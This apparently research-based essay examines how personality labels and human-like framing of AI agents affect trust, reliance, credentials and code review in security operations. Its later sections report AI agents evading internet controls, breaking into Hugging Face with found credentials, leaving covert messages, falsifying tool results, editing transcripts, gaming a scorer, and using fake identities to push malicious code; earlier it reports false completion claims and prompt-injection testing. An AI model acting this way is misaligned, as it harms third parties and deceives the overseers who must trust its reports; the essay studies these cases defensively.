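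Judging by the table, the team could better spend its time limiting how often an attacker can try. For the agent that resists 99 per cent of attempts, blocking a sender after ten failures reduces the risk from 99.3 per cent over 500 attempts to about 10 per cent. To achieve the same reduction without a lockout, the vendor would have to raise the model's resistance to about 99.98 per cent. The lockout works only if the team can recognise failed attempts and the attacker cannot easily return under another name. Requiring an analyst to approve the closure of serious alerts limits the damage when an attempt succeeds.

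### What a label adds to a test

GPT-5.5 is hard to sum up in one word. Sonar found that its vulnerability rate was among the lowest it had measured, which might suggest a careful model. But *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples. On a separate test of factual knowledge, when GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 86 per cent of the time, rather than a partly wrong one or an admission that it didn't know, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. A team that wants secure Java and a team that wants honest status reports should use the relevant test and reach different conclusions about GPT-5.5, and neither needs to decide whether the model is careful.

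The same applies to instructions planted in an alert. An "obedient" agent could be one that follows its operator's rules or one that follows anybody's. An injection test distinguishes the two by recording whose instructions the agent followed. Prama and colleagues found that obedience is one of the qualities developers' documents mention most often, and models also describe themselves as obedient, although their self-descriptions often predict their behavior poorly.

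A trait score could still be useful if adding it to a direct test improved the prediction. Suppose the rate at which agents escalate doubtful alerts has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the agents on the market. Before any testing, that is also the team's uncertainty about a new agent's rate. If a trait score correlates with the escalation rate at 0.4, the score reduces the uncertainty to 10 × √(1 − 0.4²) = 9.2 points. Trying the agent on 50 old alerts reduces it to about 4.9 points, and using both reduces it to about 4.8.

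The 0.4 in this example is a high estimate. Kocielnik and colleagues reached it only when they asked models about a specific act in the same session as the task, and Big Five scores predicted behaviour far less well. Some researchers have already switched to more specific descriptions. For example, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans* (2026) gave agents personas that stated what they intended to do when a choice carried risk, instead of a broad trait label. Descriptions closer to the behaviour in question are likely to predict it better, but they also resemble a personality less.

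### Where traits can still help

Direct tests cost money, and a team can't test everything. Wu and colleagues needed a working copy of each project, two sets of hidden tests and five security experts. A set of short prompts about how an agent handles doubt, pressure and missing information might take an afternoon and could serve as an early warning. If an agent gives way to a mildly annoyed user in a ten-minute conversation, the team has a reason to investigate further. A good result would be much weaker evidence, because the agent may behave differently with real tools and attackers.

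Vendors also recommend using profiles to match models to tasks. Sonar's *LLM coding personality traits* advises teams to choose a model for each type of task and to direct human reviewers to its known weaknesses. Wu and colleagues' results support part of this advice. The best single agent wrote secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks, but at least one of the six agents did so for 198. A team might therefore have one model review another's code, choosing a reviewer that tends to avoid the writer's mistakes. To make that choice, the team would need the models' error profiles rather than names like "senior architect".

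A profile may be most useful for noticing change. The 29 per cent rate of false completion claims that Apollo Research reported was up from 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. If a team runs the same prompts every week and the answers suddenly shift, it has a reason to repeat its security tests, even if it doesn't know what the prompts measure. This could catch changes that ability tests miss, such as emergent misalignment or the extra errors of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models. A simple measure of tone would have shown at once that the warm models had changed. But such checks can also raise false alarms over harmless changes in tone and miss dangerous changes that don't affect it.

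Decoys are the one use where a human-like personality is the goal. Defenders set up fake systems, called honeypots, to attract intruders and watch them. An intruder will soon suspect an office computer that nobody seems to use. *Inducing Personality in LLM-Based Honeypot Agents* (Newsham, Hyland and Prince, 2025) introduces SANDMAN, a system that simulates an employee using such a computer. A language model plans a working day from a list of activities that includes emails, calls, coffee and lunch. Other components carry out the tasks in ordinary programs, for example by typing a document at human speed with occasional mistakes.

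To give the simulated employees different personalities, the researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo to imagine being a certain kind of person, such as someone extraverted, outgoing and energetic. Questionnaire scores showed that the prompts changed the intended trait. Conscientiousness, for example, averaged 4.83 with a high setting, 2.02 with a low one and 3.55 with none. The prompts also changed other traits. The prompt for low openness, meant to make an employee unimaginative, also reduced extraversion from 3.65 to 2.10.

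The researchers then generated 500 schedules to see how the model planned a day when it had no assigned personality. The order of tasks in the prompt strongly affected the schedule, much as question order affects questionnaire answers, so the researchers tried shuffling the list and adding a system message. Assigning personalities changed the schedules in distinct ways. A follow-up, *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* (2025), studied how assigned traits affect which tasks an agent chooses and puts first.

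In a decoy, a trait label has a use that a direct test of security behaviour does not, because it specifies how the simulated employee should behave. The simulated employee doesn't need a stable character, as long as the system prompt makes it behave consistently enough to fool an observer. These experiments measured questionnaire scores and schedules, not whether the decoys would hold a real intruder's attention longer. A decoy's personality also need not be human. *Network and Device Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments* (2026) describes a decoy that imitates an industrial control device. Its "personality" is a file of information about the device, which helps the model give an intruder the same answers each time.

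## Whether human-like description and design increase trust

Team members who often hear the alert agent called "careful" may become more willing to let it close alerts alone, even if the word doesn't help predict what the agent will do. Critics of human-like language about AI warn of this effect, and many designers add human-like features to produce it. Experiments find it less consistently than either group tends to assume.

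Anthropomorphism means describing or treating a non-human thing as if it had human qualities. Designers can encourage it with cues, such as naming the agent Sam and having it write "I'm not comfortable closing this one," and writers can do so with wording, such as a brochure saying the agent "knows" an attack when it sees one. Users can also infer human qualities on their own, as the analysts did when they began calling the agent careful after watching it for two months.

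Users can attribute human-like abilities to a system that has no human-like design. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested a plain-text translation page with no avatar, voice or conversation. In a comparison with 306 participants, those who saw more faithful translations of simple stories rated the translations higher for quality, and the system higher for intelligence and for human-like abilities to understand and plan. Removing an agent's name and photo would therefore not stop analysts from seeing it as a colleague.

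### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do its job well. Reliance is behavior, such as accepting the system's advice without checking it. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the system is at the task.

Suppose the agent is right about 95 per cent of phishing reports but only 60 per cent of odd logins. An analyst rates their trust in it as 3 out of 7 for both kinds of alert. Because the night shift is busy, the analyst still accepts nearly every recommendation without opening a log, so their reliance is high despite their low trust. Their trust is also not calibrated, because it is the same for both kinds of alert even though the agent is much more trustworthy on phishing.

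*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly. A feature that makes people accept more of both reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so a rise in trust or reliance is not good or bad in itself.

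### Human-like wording

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording alone in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two short pitches for each product. One pitch used human-like language, such as "decides", "monitors", "neurons" or "tells", and the other avoided it. For each pair, the 954 participants saw a human-like pitch for one product and a plain pitch for the other. They chose the product they would trust more for their own use, the one they expected to give better output, or both.

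Participants chose the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 decisions about their own trust, or 51.0 per cent. If we treat the decisions as independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. An overall preference of more than a few points is therefore unlikely, at least for pitches of this kind.

The effect varied by product. Participants tended to prefer human-like descriptions of recommender systems and personal assistants, but in the first of two studies they preferred plain descriptions of drones. Words such as "know" and "decide" seemed to work best in that study, where they described the recommenders and assistants. In the second study, Inie and colleagues described those products with words such as "monitor" and "choose", and participants again leaned towards the human-like versions, so the product probably mattered more than the kind of wording. Many participants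 explained their choices by what could go wrong, and one said they would trust AI more to carry goods than to carry people.

The products were fictional, and a pitch of under 80 words contains little human-like language. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested longer exposure in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed participants a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A control group watched no video. Among 470 people without specialist knowledge of AI, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions.

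Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and also had them use a model's answers to look up facts. Those who had seen the machine video, which explained how the model produces text, were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Descriptions can therefore affect reliance as well as opinions.

### Human-like design

The strongest evidence that human-like design increases trust comes from robots and service agents. *Talking body*, a study of bodies and voices in social agents, summarises two meta-analyses. One covers 78 studies of human-robot interaction with about 6,000 participants and finds that human-like features have a medium-sized positive effect, including on trust. The other covers 108 samples, with about 11,000 participants, of people dealing with robots, chatbots and other service agents, and also finds a positive effect on trust. A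 robot can have a face, a voice and a body in the same room as the user, so these averages may be a poor guide to how people respond to a chat window with a name at the top.

Experiments on AI systems have been less conclusive. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, includes several experiments in which human-like cues had no effect on trust or affected it only under certain conditions. The studies had 197 participants on average. With that many people split into two groups, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Some of the experiments that found no effect may therefore have missed a small one.

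*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to look for smaller effects. In six countries, 2,400 people chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a human name and emoji, an informal tone, varying response times and a warm, curious manner. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Participants then played a trust game with real incentives, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI.

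The human-like version scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, but participants entrusted it with almost the same amount (d = 0.002). Further tests ruled out an effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations. People engaged more with the human-like version, for example by sending more messages. The design did not change how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think may explain why trust stayed the same. The effect on trust may vary by country. Brazilian participants reported more trust in human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of them, but each version had only about 100 participants per country. The researchers warn that small talk about food may not predict what happens when more is at stake.

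In an experiment from *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a human-like or machine-like writing style. On a seven-point scale, human-like writing raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points and the human photo raised it by 0.20, while the name made no difference.

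The researchers measured cognitive trust, which is confidence in an adviser's competence and reliability, and affective trust, which rests on its apparent warmth and goodwill. None of the cues, alone or combined, significantly changed either kind of trust. But participants who saw the adviser as more human-like also trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

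Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism increases trust and so reduces perceived risk. But they randomly assigned which cues participants saw, not how human-like they found the adviser, and someone who already likes chatbots may rate one as both more human and more trustworthy. The study detected no effect of the cues themselves on trust, but it could have missed a small one. The fully human-like adviser scored 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the fully machine-like one, and each extra point was associated with 0.22 points more cognitive trust. Even if that association were entirely causal, the full set of cues would raise cognitive trust by only 0.57 × 0.22 = 0.13 points. About 157 people saw each version, too few to detect such a small difference reliably.

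Perceived risk also depended on how much participants thought they knew about finance. The table shows how perceived risk changed with each extra point of perceived human-likeness.

| Self-rated financial knowledge | Change linked to cognitive trust | Remaining direct change |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| High | −0.06 | +0.16 |

The columns add up to −0.05 for people with little knowledge and +0.10 for those with a lot. Novices saw slightly less risk in following the advice of a more human-like adviser, while people who considered themselves knowledgeable saw more. The researchers suggest that an emotional tone may sound like a sales pitch. The effects are small, and the whole model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in perceived risk.

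KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users by Andrew Chen's team at the University of Kansas. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link to perceived risk. The survey can't establish the headline's causal claim, because people who worry little about security may enjoy these devices more. It also measured perceived risk, not whether users did anything unsafe with the assistants.

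### Why the results conflict

The results are mixed partly because names and verbs are weak cues compared with how a system behaves. In an earlier part of their research, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23 per cent the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, although 75 per cent had rated the chatbot as conscious in a questionnaire. When an experiment changes only the chatbot's name, both groups still have a fluent conversation with it, so the name may have little further effect.

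In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from language models that were always right, right half the time or always wrong. Conversations with a model were substantially more persuasive than fixed hints, and more persuasive than conversations with human advisers. A good track record helped the models more than the humans.

Studies also use "trust" to mean different things. The financial and voice-assistant studies used questionnaires, while the trust game measured what people did with points. Even two questionnaire measures can give different results. In Mao and colleagues' translation study, the more faithful versions of simple stories increased trust in the system's work, but not how willing participants said they were to give it personal information. A finding that human-like design raises "trust" could therefore mean that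 people like the system, expect correct answers from it or would give it access to their data.

Experts and lay users also respond differently. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and members of the public recruited online judged tutoring decisions with AI suggestions. When participants saw only the AI's label and that label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public 76 per cent. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

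### Reliance on wrong advice

Human-like design is most dangerous if it makes people accept advice they should reject. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this by giving 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was either warm or neutral. For each participant, the chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. One incorrect answer named Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Participants could check any answer, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

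When the chatbots were wrong, participants agreed more with the warm one than with the neutral one. Being able to check the answers did not solve the problem, because some people checked every answer and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on their existing views of chatbots than on the answers themselves. Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but an ordinary web search was not. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which users trusted an extraverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

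Warmth can make people trust a model more, and training a model to be warm also made it less accurate in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments. An anxious analyst who suggests the wrong explanation for an alert might therefore get more wrong answers from a warm agent and be more willing to believe them.

Whether extra reliance does harm depends on how often the system is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice that was correct 75 per cent of the time. The interfaces differed in richness, not in how human they seemed, but accuracy matters in the same way for any feature that makes people accept more advice.

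| | Simpler interface | Richer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |

People followed more of both the good and the bad advice with the richer interface, so it did not help them tell the two apart. It still improved their decisions overall, because 75 per cent of the advice was good. People decided correctly in 61.8 per cent of cases with the simpler interface (0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8) and in 66.9 per cent with the richer one. If the share of correct advice is p, the richer interface adds 9.6 × p percentage points from good advice and loses 8.4 × (1 − p) points from bad advice. The gain and loss are equal when p is about 0.47, and below that the richer interface would make decisions worse.

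An attacker can push p far below its usual value. The alert agent may be right about 95 per cent of ordinary alerts but wrong about nearly all of those an intruder has designed to fool it. A friendly manner that saves time on ordinary alerts would then help the intruder.

### Matching personalities to people

Some researchers hope to improve people's work with AI by giving the AI a suitable personality. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 1,258 people with GPT-4o agents to create advertisements for a think tank. Each agent was prompted to be high or low, at random, in each Big Five trait. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace where the agent could chat, edit text and choose images. The researchers didn't tell participants until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI, so the results reflect how the agents behaved rather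 than what participants thought of AI.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the 7,266 advertisements. Agents prompted to be conscientious lowered the quality of the text on average, and extraverted ones raised it. The effects also depended on the human partner's personality. Conscientious agents were worst for extraverted people, whose advertisements scored up to 0.39 standard deviations lower. That figure compares people at opposite ends of the extraversion scale, so the difference between two typical people would be smaller. Conscientious people wrote better text with conscientious agents and worse with agreeable ones.

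Pairings had no statistically reliable effect on how participants rated the teamwork, although the study could have missed small effects. So people may not notice when a partner's style is making their work worse. In the three worst pairings, the agents questioned their human partners slightly less and took direction slightly more than agents set low on the same trait.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people talked to assistants with assigned traits and opinions. Participants preferred the assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy. A security-alert agent that adapted to each analyst's theories could therefore gain the whole team's trust without getting better at finding attacks.

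Ju and Aral also ran a sample of the advertisements on the social network X, where they received nearly five million views. Advertisements rated one standard deviation higher for text quality had a 7.0 per cent higher click rate. Ju and Aral multiplied 7.0 by 0.39 to estimate that a better pairing could raise click rates by about 2.7 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the 0.39 comes from a combined score for text, images and appeal, while the 7.0 comes from text alone. The researchers also have a commercial interest in the idea. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they co-founded Pairium AI, which is developing technology to personalise AI.

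### From "it seems conscientious" to "it will be careful here"

An analyst who lets the agent close alerts because its notes are thorough is assuming that the notes are a sign of conscientiousness, that the agent will show the same trait on the next alert, and that a conscientious agent will reach the right verdict.

Among people, writing style is reasonable evidence of working habits. In an invented example, suppose half of all new colleagues check their evidence carefully. Of those who do, 80 per cent write precise notes that admit uncertainty, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The probability that a colleague who writes such notes is a careful checker is

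0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73 per cent

Post-training can teach a model to write such notes whether or not it checks anything. If 95 per cent of careful agents and 90 per cent of careless ones write them, the same calculation shows that a note raises the probability that an agent is careful only from 50 to 51 per cent. An agent's description of itself as thorough is no better evidence, because such descriptions often fail to predict what models do.

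The advertising experiment shows that a trait word can be a poor guide to an agent's work. Ju and Aral compared the agents' messages to check that the prompts had changed their behaviour. The main sign of conscientiousness was a longer first message, and the differences for all five traits were small, between 0.12 and 0.17 standard deviations. Ju and Aral say that their prompts produce styles of behaviour, not underlying psychological traits. A reader might well call the writer of a long, orderly first message conscientious, but the conscientious agents' teams produced worse text on average.

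Even an agent that really does check its evidence may skip this when a manager wants a quick answer or when its task changes from giving advice to running commands.

A careful agent can also reach the wrong verdict. It could compare three logs and dismiss an alert about a real attack because the intruder had altered all three. When people call a human analyst careful, they usually assume the analyst has the training to recognise a suspicious log. When they call an agent careful, they may assume it has the same skill, even if nobody has tested whether it does.

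## How human-like framing enters security decisions

The team may start by letting its agent close alerts on its own. If the agent does well, someone will propose giving it credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems), and later merging its scripts into the team's software. If it closes an alert about a real attack, someone will have to explain what happened. People make such decisions about colleagues by asking who vouches for them and how they have behaved. A human-like description of the agent encourages the team to ask the same questions about software.

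### What studies of security staff have found

Researchers who study AI advice at work worry most about automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. An analyst with this bias would accept an AI's "safe to close" even though the next screen shows a login from an unknown country. According to the same report, the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

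In an early study of what security staff expected from AI, *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, most of them in senior management. At the time, only about a third of organisations used AI security tools or planned to. The experts would use AI for monitoring and for sifting large amounts of data, and leave communication and knowledge of the organisation to people. They found it harder to decide how much an AI tool should do without approval. They weighed the type of task, the benefits and risks, and their trust in the tool, which depended especially on whether they could see how it reached its results.

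*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from security operations centres in 17 organisations. Most valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks. Security teams usually complain about false alarms, but these practitioners worried more that colleagues would rely on a model and miss a real attack. The interviewers had asked everyone to assess five listed risks, including over-reliance, which may have made that worry more prominent. The paper also warns that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check a model's output.

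*ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an AI assistant that suggests which background information to look at when assessing a security alert. Non-experts who used it classified alerts 21.1 per cent more accurately and took 24 per cent less time. In a few cases, though, accepting a suggestion led to a worse decision.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of real work. Two researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre for 14 months and built an agent that gathers evidence on an alert and drafts the report. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 alerts over about three months. They kept at least part of the agent's text in 91 per cent of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommended action in 69 per cent. So the analysts often accepted the agent's investigation but made the judgement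 themselves.

Analysts changed many of the agent's verdicts because of their local knowledge. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same kind of network connection, which looks suspicious on its own but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. Analysts also closed as harmless seven alerts that the agent had called malicious in its draft. The researchers judged one of these a clear error by the agent, which had reported that a malware sample was on the user's computer when the sample appeared in the alert only as background. The other six were matters of judgement.

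In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on just three alerts. It reported its lookups as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating them by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page the agent consulted, and analysts used it on 105 alerts in the next nine weeks. Banstola and colleagues think the screenshots persuaded the analysts because the model could write false text but could not produce the images. However, the analysts were also gaining practice during those weeks, and three alerts are too few for a reliable baseline.

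None of these studies isolates the effect of an agent's personality or name. Banstola and colleagues call their agent a companion, but they did not compare it with an identical agent under another name. They also did not measure whether its verdicts were correct, so we can't tell whether the analysts relied on it too much or too little. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little research on how even ordinary design choices, such as how to show a model's confidence, affect analysts' decisions. A direct experiment would give two groups of analysts the same alerts and the same verdicts, some of them wrong, but attribute the verdicts to "Sally" for one group and "Triage service 3" for the other. It would then count how many wrong verdicts each group accepted.

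### The argument over named agents

Some writers have warned against human-like framing without such an experiment. In *When AI becomes 'Sally from accounts'*, Sandle warned businesses in October 2026 that giving an agent a name, a job title and a personality could make automation easier to use but also "dangerously easy to trust". Owen-Jackson makes a similar case to security staff in *The dangers of anthropomorphizing AI*, an article on IBM's website. Owen-Jackson argues that when people can hardly tell an assistant from a person, they are more likely to trust it with sensitive decisions and to tell it trade secrets, which the provider may store and use for training.

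The IBM article offers no experiment. In its most striking example, a finance worker paid out 25 million dollars after a video call with a fake version of the company's chief financial officer. That fraud worked because the worker believed the caller was a particular real person, so it differs from the case of an assistant that everyone knows is software. A name like "Sally from accounts" could still lead staff to treat an assistant as a particular person. If they are used to payment requests from Sally, an attacker can send one in her name, and they have no face or voice to compare it with.

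*Personality of AI Security Agents*, an opinion piece for people who build and use security tools, argues the other way. Analysts spend whole days reading logs, and many burn out. Its author pays for Claude mainly because it is pleasant to use, and thinks security tools should be too. This concern is reasonable, because an analyst who dislikes a tool may stop consulting it even when it is right. But the piece has no data on whether an engaging persona improves anyone's work. Banstola and colleagues' analysts started using their agent when it supplied screenshots, without any change to its personality.

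Much of what the author wants from an agent is information, including what it could not check and how confident it is in its findings, such as 8 out of 10 that a flaw is real. A team can test these scores and correct for them, but it has no similar way to correct for a reassuring tone. About 80 per cent of the findings an agent scores at 8 out of 10 should turn out to be real. If only half do, the team knows to discount the score.

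Names have weak effects in general trust experiments, so a friendly name in the chat window is probably a small risk. It does more harm in records of decisions. A permission list or an approval form should identify the product, its version and the person responsible for it, because "Sally approved this" leaves out all three.

### Accepting a verdict on an alert

An analyst can usually act on a trusted colleague's confident "safe to close." An analyst who treats an AI agent's note the same way may not check whether the agent opened the log or how its accuracy varies between kinds of alert. Mistakes are hard to notice because real attacks are rare. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts at large operations handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises.

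In the following invented example, the agent writes with more confidence about one kind of alert than another. The team tests the agent on old alerts whose causes the team knows, including 100 real attacks for each kind of alert, and applies the results to a typical month.

| | Odd logins | Phishing reports |
|---|---|---|
| Typical note from the agent | "Known user, known device. Safe to close." | "Probably harmless, but I couldn't open the attachment." |
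| Real attacks closed in the test | 30 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Harmless alerts closed in the test | 95% | 80% |
| Alerts in a month | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Real attacks among them | 10 | 50 |
| Real attacks the agent would close in a month | 3 | 1.5 |
| Share of its closures that are correct | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Going by tone, the team would let the agent close odd logins and keep an analyst on phishing reports. Suppose the analysts take the same test without the agent and wrongly close 10 of the 100 attacks of each kind. Each month they would miss one login attack, compared with the agent's three, and five phishing attacks, compared with the agent's 1.5. The team would therefore miss fewer attacks with the opposite arrangement, putting analysts on the logins and the agent on the phishing reports.

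The team would not notice this from ordinary use of the agent. It closes alerts for about 5,690 harmless logins and three attacks, so 99.95 per cent of its closures are correct. An analyst who reviewed 100 closed alerts at random would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding a missed attack. An agent that closed every login alert without reading it would still be right 99.8 per cent of the time. The team needs to know what share of real attacks the agent closes, which it can learn only from a test that contains enough of them.

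The test has limits too. The difference between 30 and 10 missed login attacks is too large to be chance, but the difference between 3 and 10 missed phishing attacks might be, so the team should test more phishing attacks before it removes the analyst. An intruder who studies the agent will also look for attacks that are not in the test. The test should resemble the job as well. If the agent is given the relevant file, the test won't show whether it can find the file itself. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a benchmark in which the agent starts with a single alert and has to search a working log system for evidence, as an analyst would.

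Human review can reduce false alarms but also cause a team to miss more attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect of having analysts who recognise 90 per cent of real attacks check a system's alarms. If they have time to check only 12 per cent of the alarms, the system and analysts together catch 97.1 per cent of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 12.6 per cent. If they check every alarm, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7 per cent, but they wrongly dismiss some real attacks, so the share caught falls to 88.5 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a team should measure its own analysts' performance as well as the agent's.

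Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation can also reduce over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations reduced it only when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone, which fits the analysts' response to screenshots. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

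### Granting credentials

Employers often give a new employee a few permissions and add more after some months of good work. Applying this practice to the agent would mean giving it a password after two months of careful alert handling, even though that record covers only reading alerts and the password may allow much more. An employee who is given a key also understands what it is for, whereas a password allows anything the system behind it will accept.

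An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates the difference. During internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They used other people's credentials that they found online and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents were trying to solve the tests. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for a store of software packages so that they could install tools. In May, agents had begun using that credential to leave one another messages in the store, without having to break any control. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July, after agents had taken over the store, but agents in later tests found other ways to leave messages and then to reach the internet.

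A personality assessment would have helped little in deciding whether to give these agents that credential. A list of everything the credential allowed, including writing to the store, would have helped more. It also mattered that the agents shared the credential. An employer thinks of a new colleague as one person with one account, but a developer can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once. If they all use the same credential, the store's own records may not show which copy did what, and the developer cannot withdraw one copy's access without cutting off the rest.

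Banstola and colleagues made the credential decision easier by limiting their agent to a fixed list of read-only functions. A failed run therefore wasted an investigation but left the university's systems unchanged. Leaked information could still do harm, so the researchers ran the model on a computer inside the centre.

Some teams will want an agent that can act. In Thurner and colleagues' study, one analyst considered automated responses too risky, while another argued that delay was riskier because an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Both could be right about different actions. Locking an ordinary user's account overnight is usually easy to undo, but deleting it may not be. A team can therefore grant permissions one action at a time, after asking how much damage the action could do, how quickly someone would notice and whether anyone could reverse it.

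### Merging code

Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes, but maintainers decide which changes to merge. They cannot examine every line with equal care, so their decisions depend partly on a contributor's reputation, manner and supporters, all of which an AI agent can imitate.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that an agent it was testing had tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project during a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

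The fake identities were a direct attempt to exploit human framing. When several people independently recommend a change, their agreement is good evidence for it, but the agreement adds nothing if one agent wrote all the messages. This attempt failed, and a single case cannot show how often such attempts would succeed. However, AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, because it depended on human vigilance.

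A team that merges code from its own agent is more likely to encounter working but insecure code than deliberate deception. The best agent in Wu and colleagues' tests wrote code that both worked and resisted attack in only about a quarter of tasks. This error rate suggests that the code needs closer review, even though calling such an agent a "senior developer" implies that a lighter review is enough. Useful evidence would include results of attacks run against the new code, a record of the files the agent changed, and its past error rate in the same programming language.

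Many teams also have an AI system review code. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A human reviewer might make the first kind by removing a necessary check because the AI called it redundant, and the second by skipping a file because the AI had no comments on it. Errors of omission are harder to catch because the AI has made no statement that anyone could question.

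Adding a second AI reviewer, as one would ask a second colleague, may not make a code review safer. *Trusting the Tool* examines one reason, which is that a language model reviewing code may itself rely too heavily on a scanning program's report that the code is safe. If both reviewers read the same scanner report, a flaw that the scanner misses can get past them too. The team should find out what each reviewer looked at before counting their approvals as independent.

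### Explaining an incident

After the alert agent closes an alert about a real attack, the team may first ask it why. A human analyst would remember something of the decision, although people also misremember their reasons. In a new session, the agent has only the text that the software gives it. It may answer, "I gave too much weight to the known device," which sounds like a memory but may be a plausible guess based on the case file. Notes the agent wrote while working are better evidence, and the log system's record of which searches it ran is better still.

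The investigation at OpenAI shows why outside records matter. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found in about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents had used a message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their notes, they most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. These examples were easy to spot. Some agents also tried to edit their transcripts, but they failed because the investigators' copies came from a source the agents had not managed to change.

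Commentators soon disagreed about how to describe all this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of a sequence of AI "civilizations". Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* rejects both "civilizations" and "rogue". Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends human terms on the grounds that they predict behaviour better than thinking of the agents as programs that recombine patterns in text.

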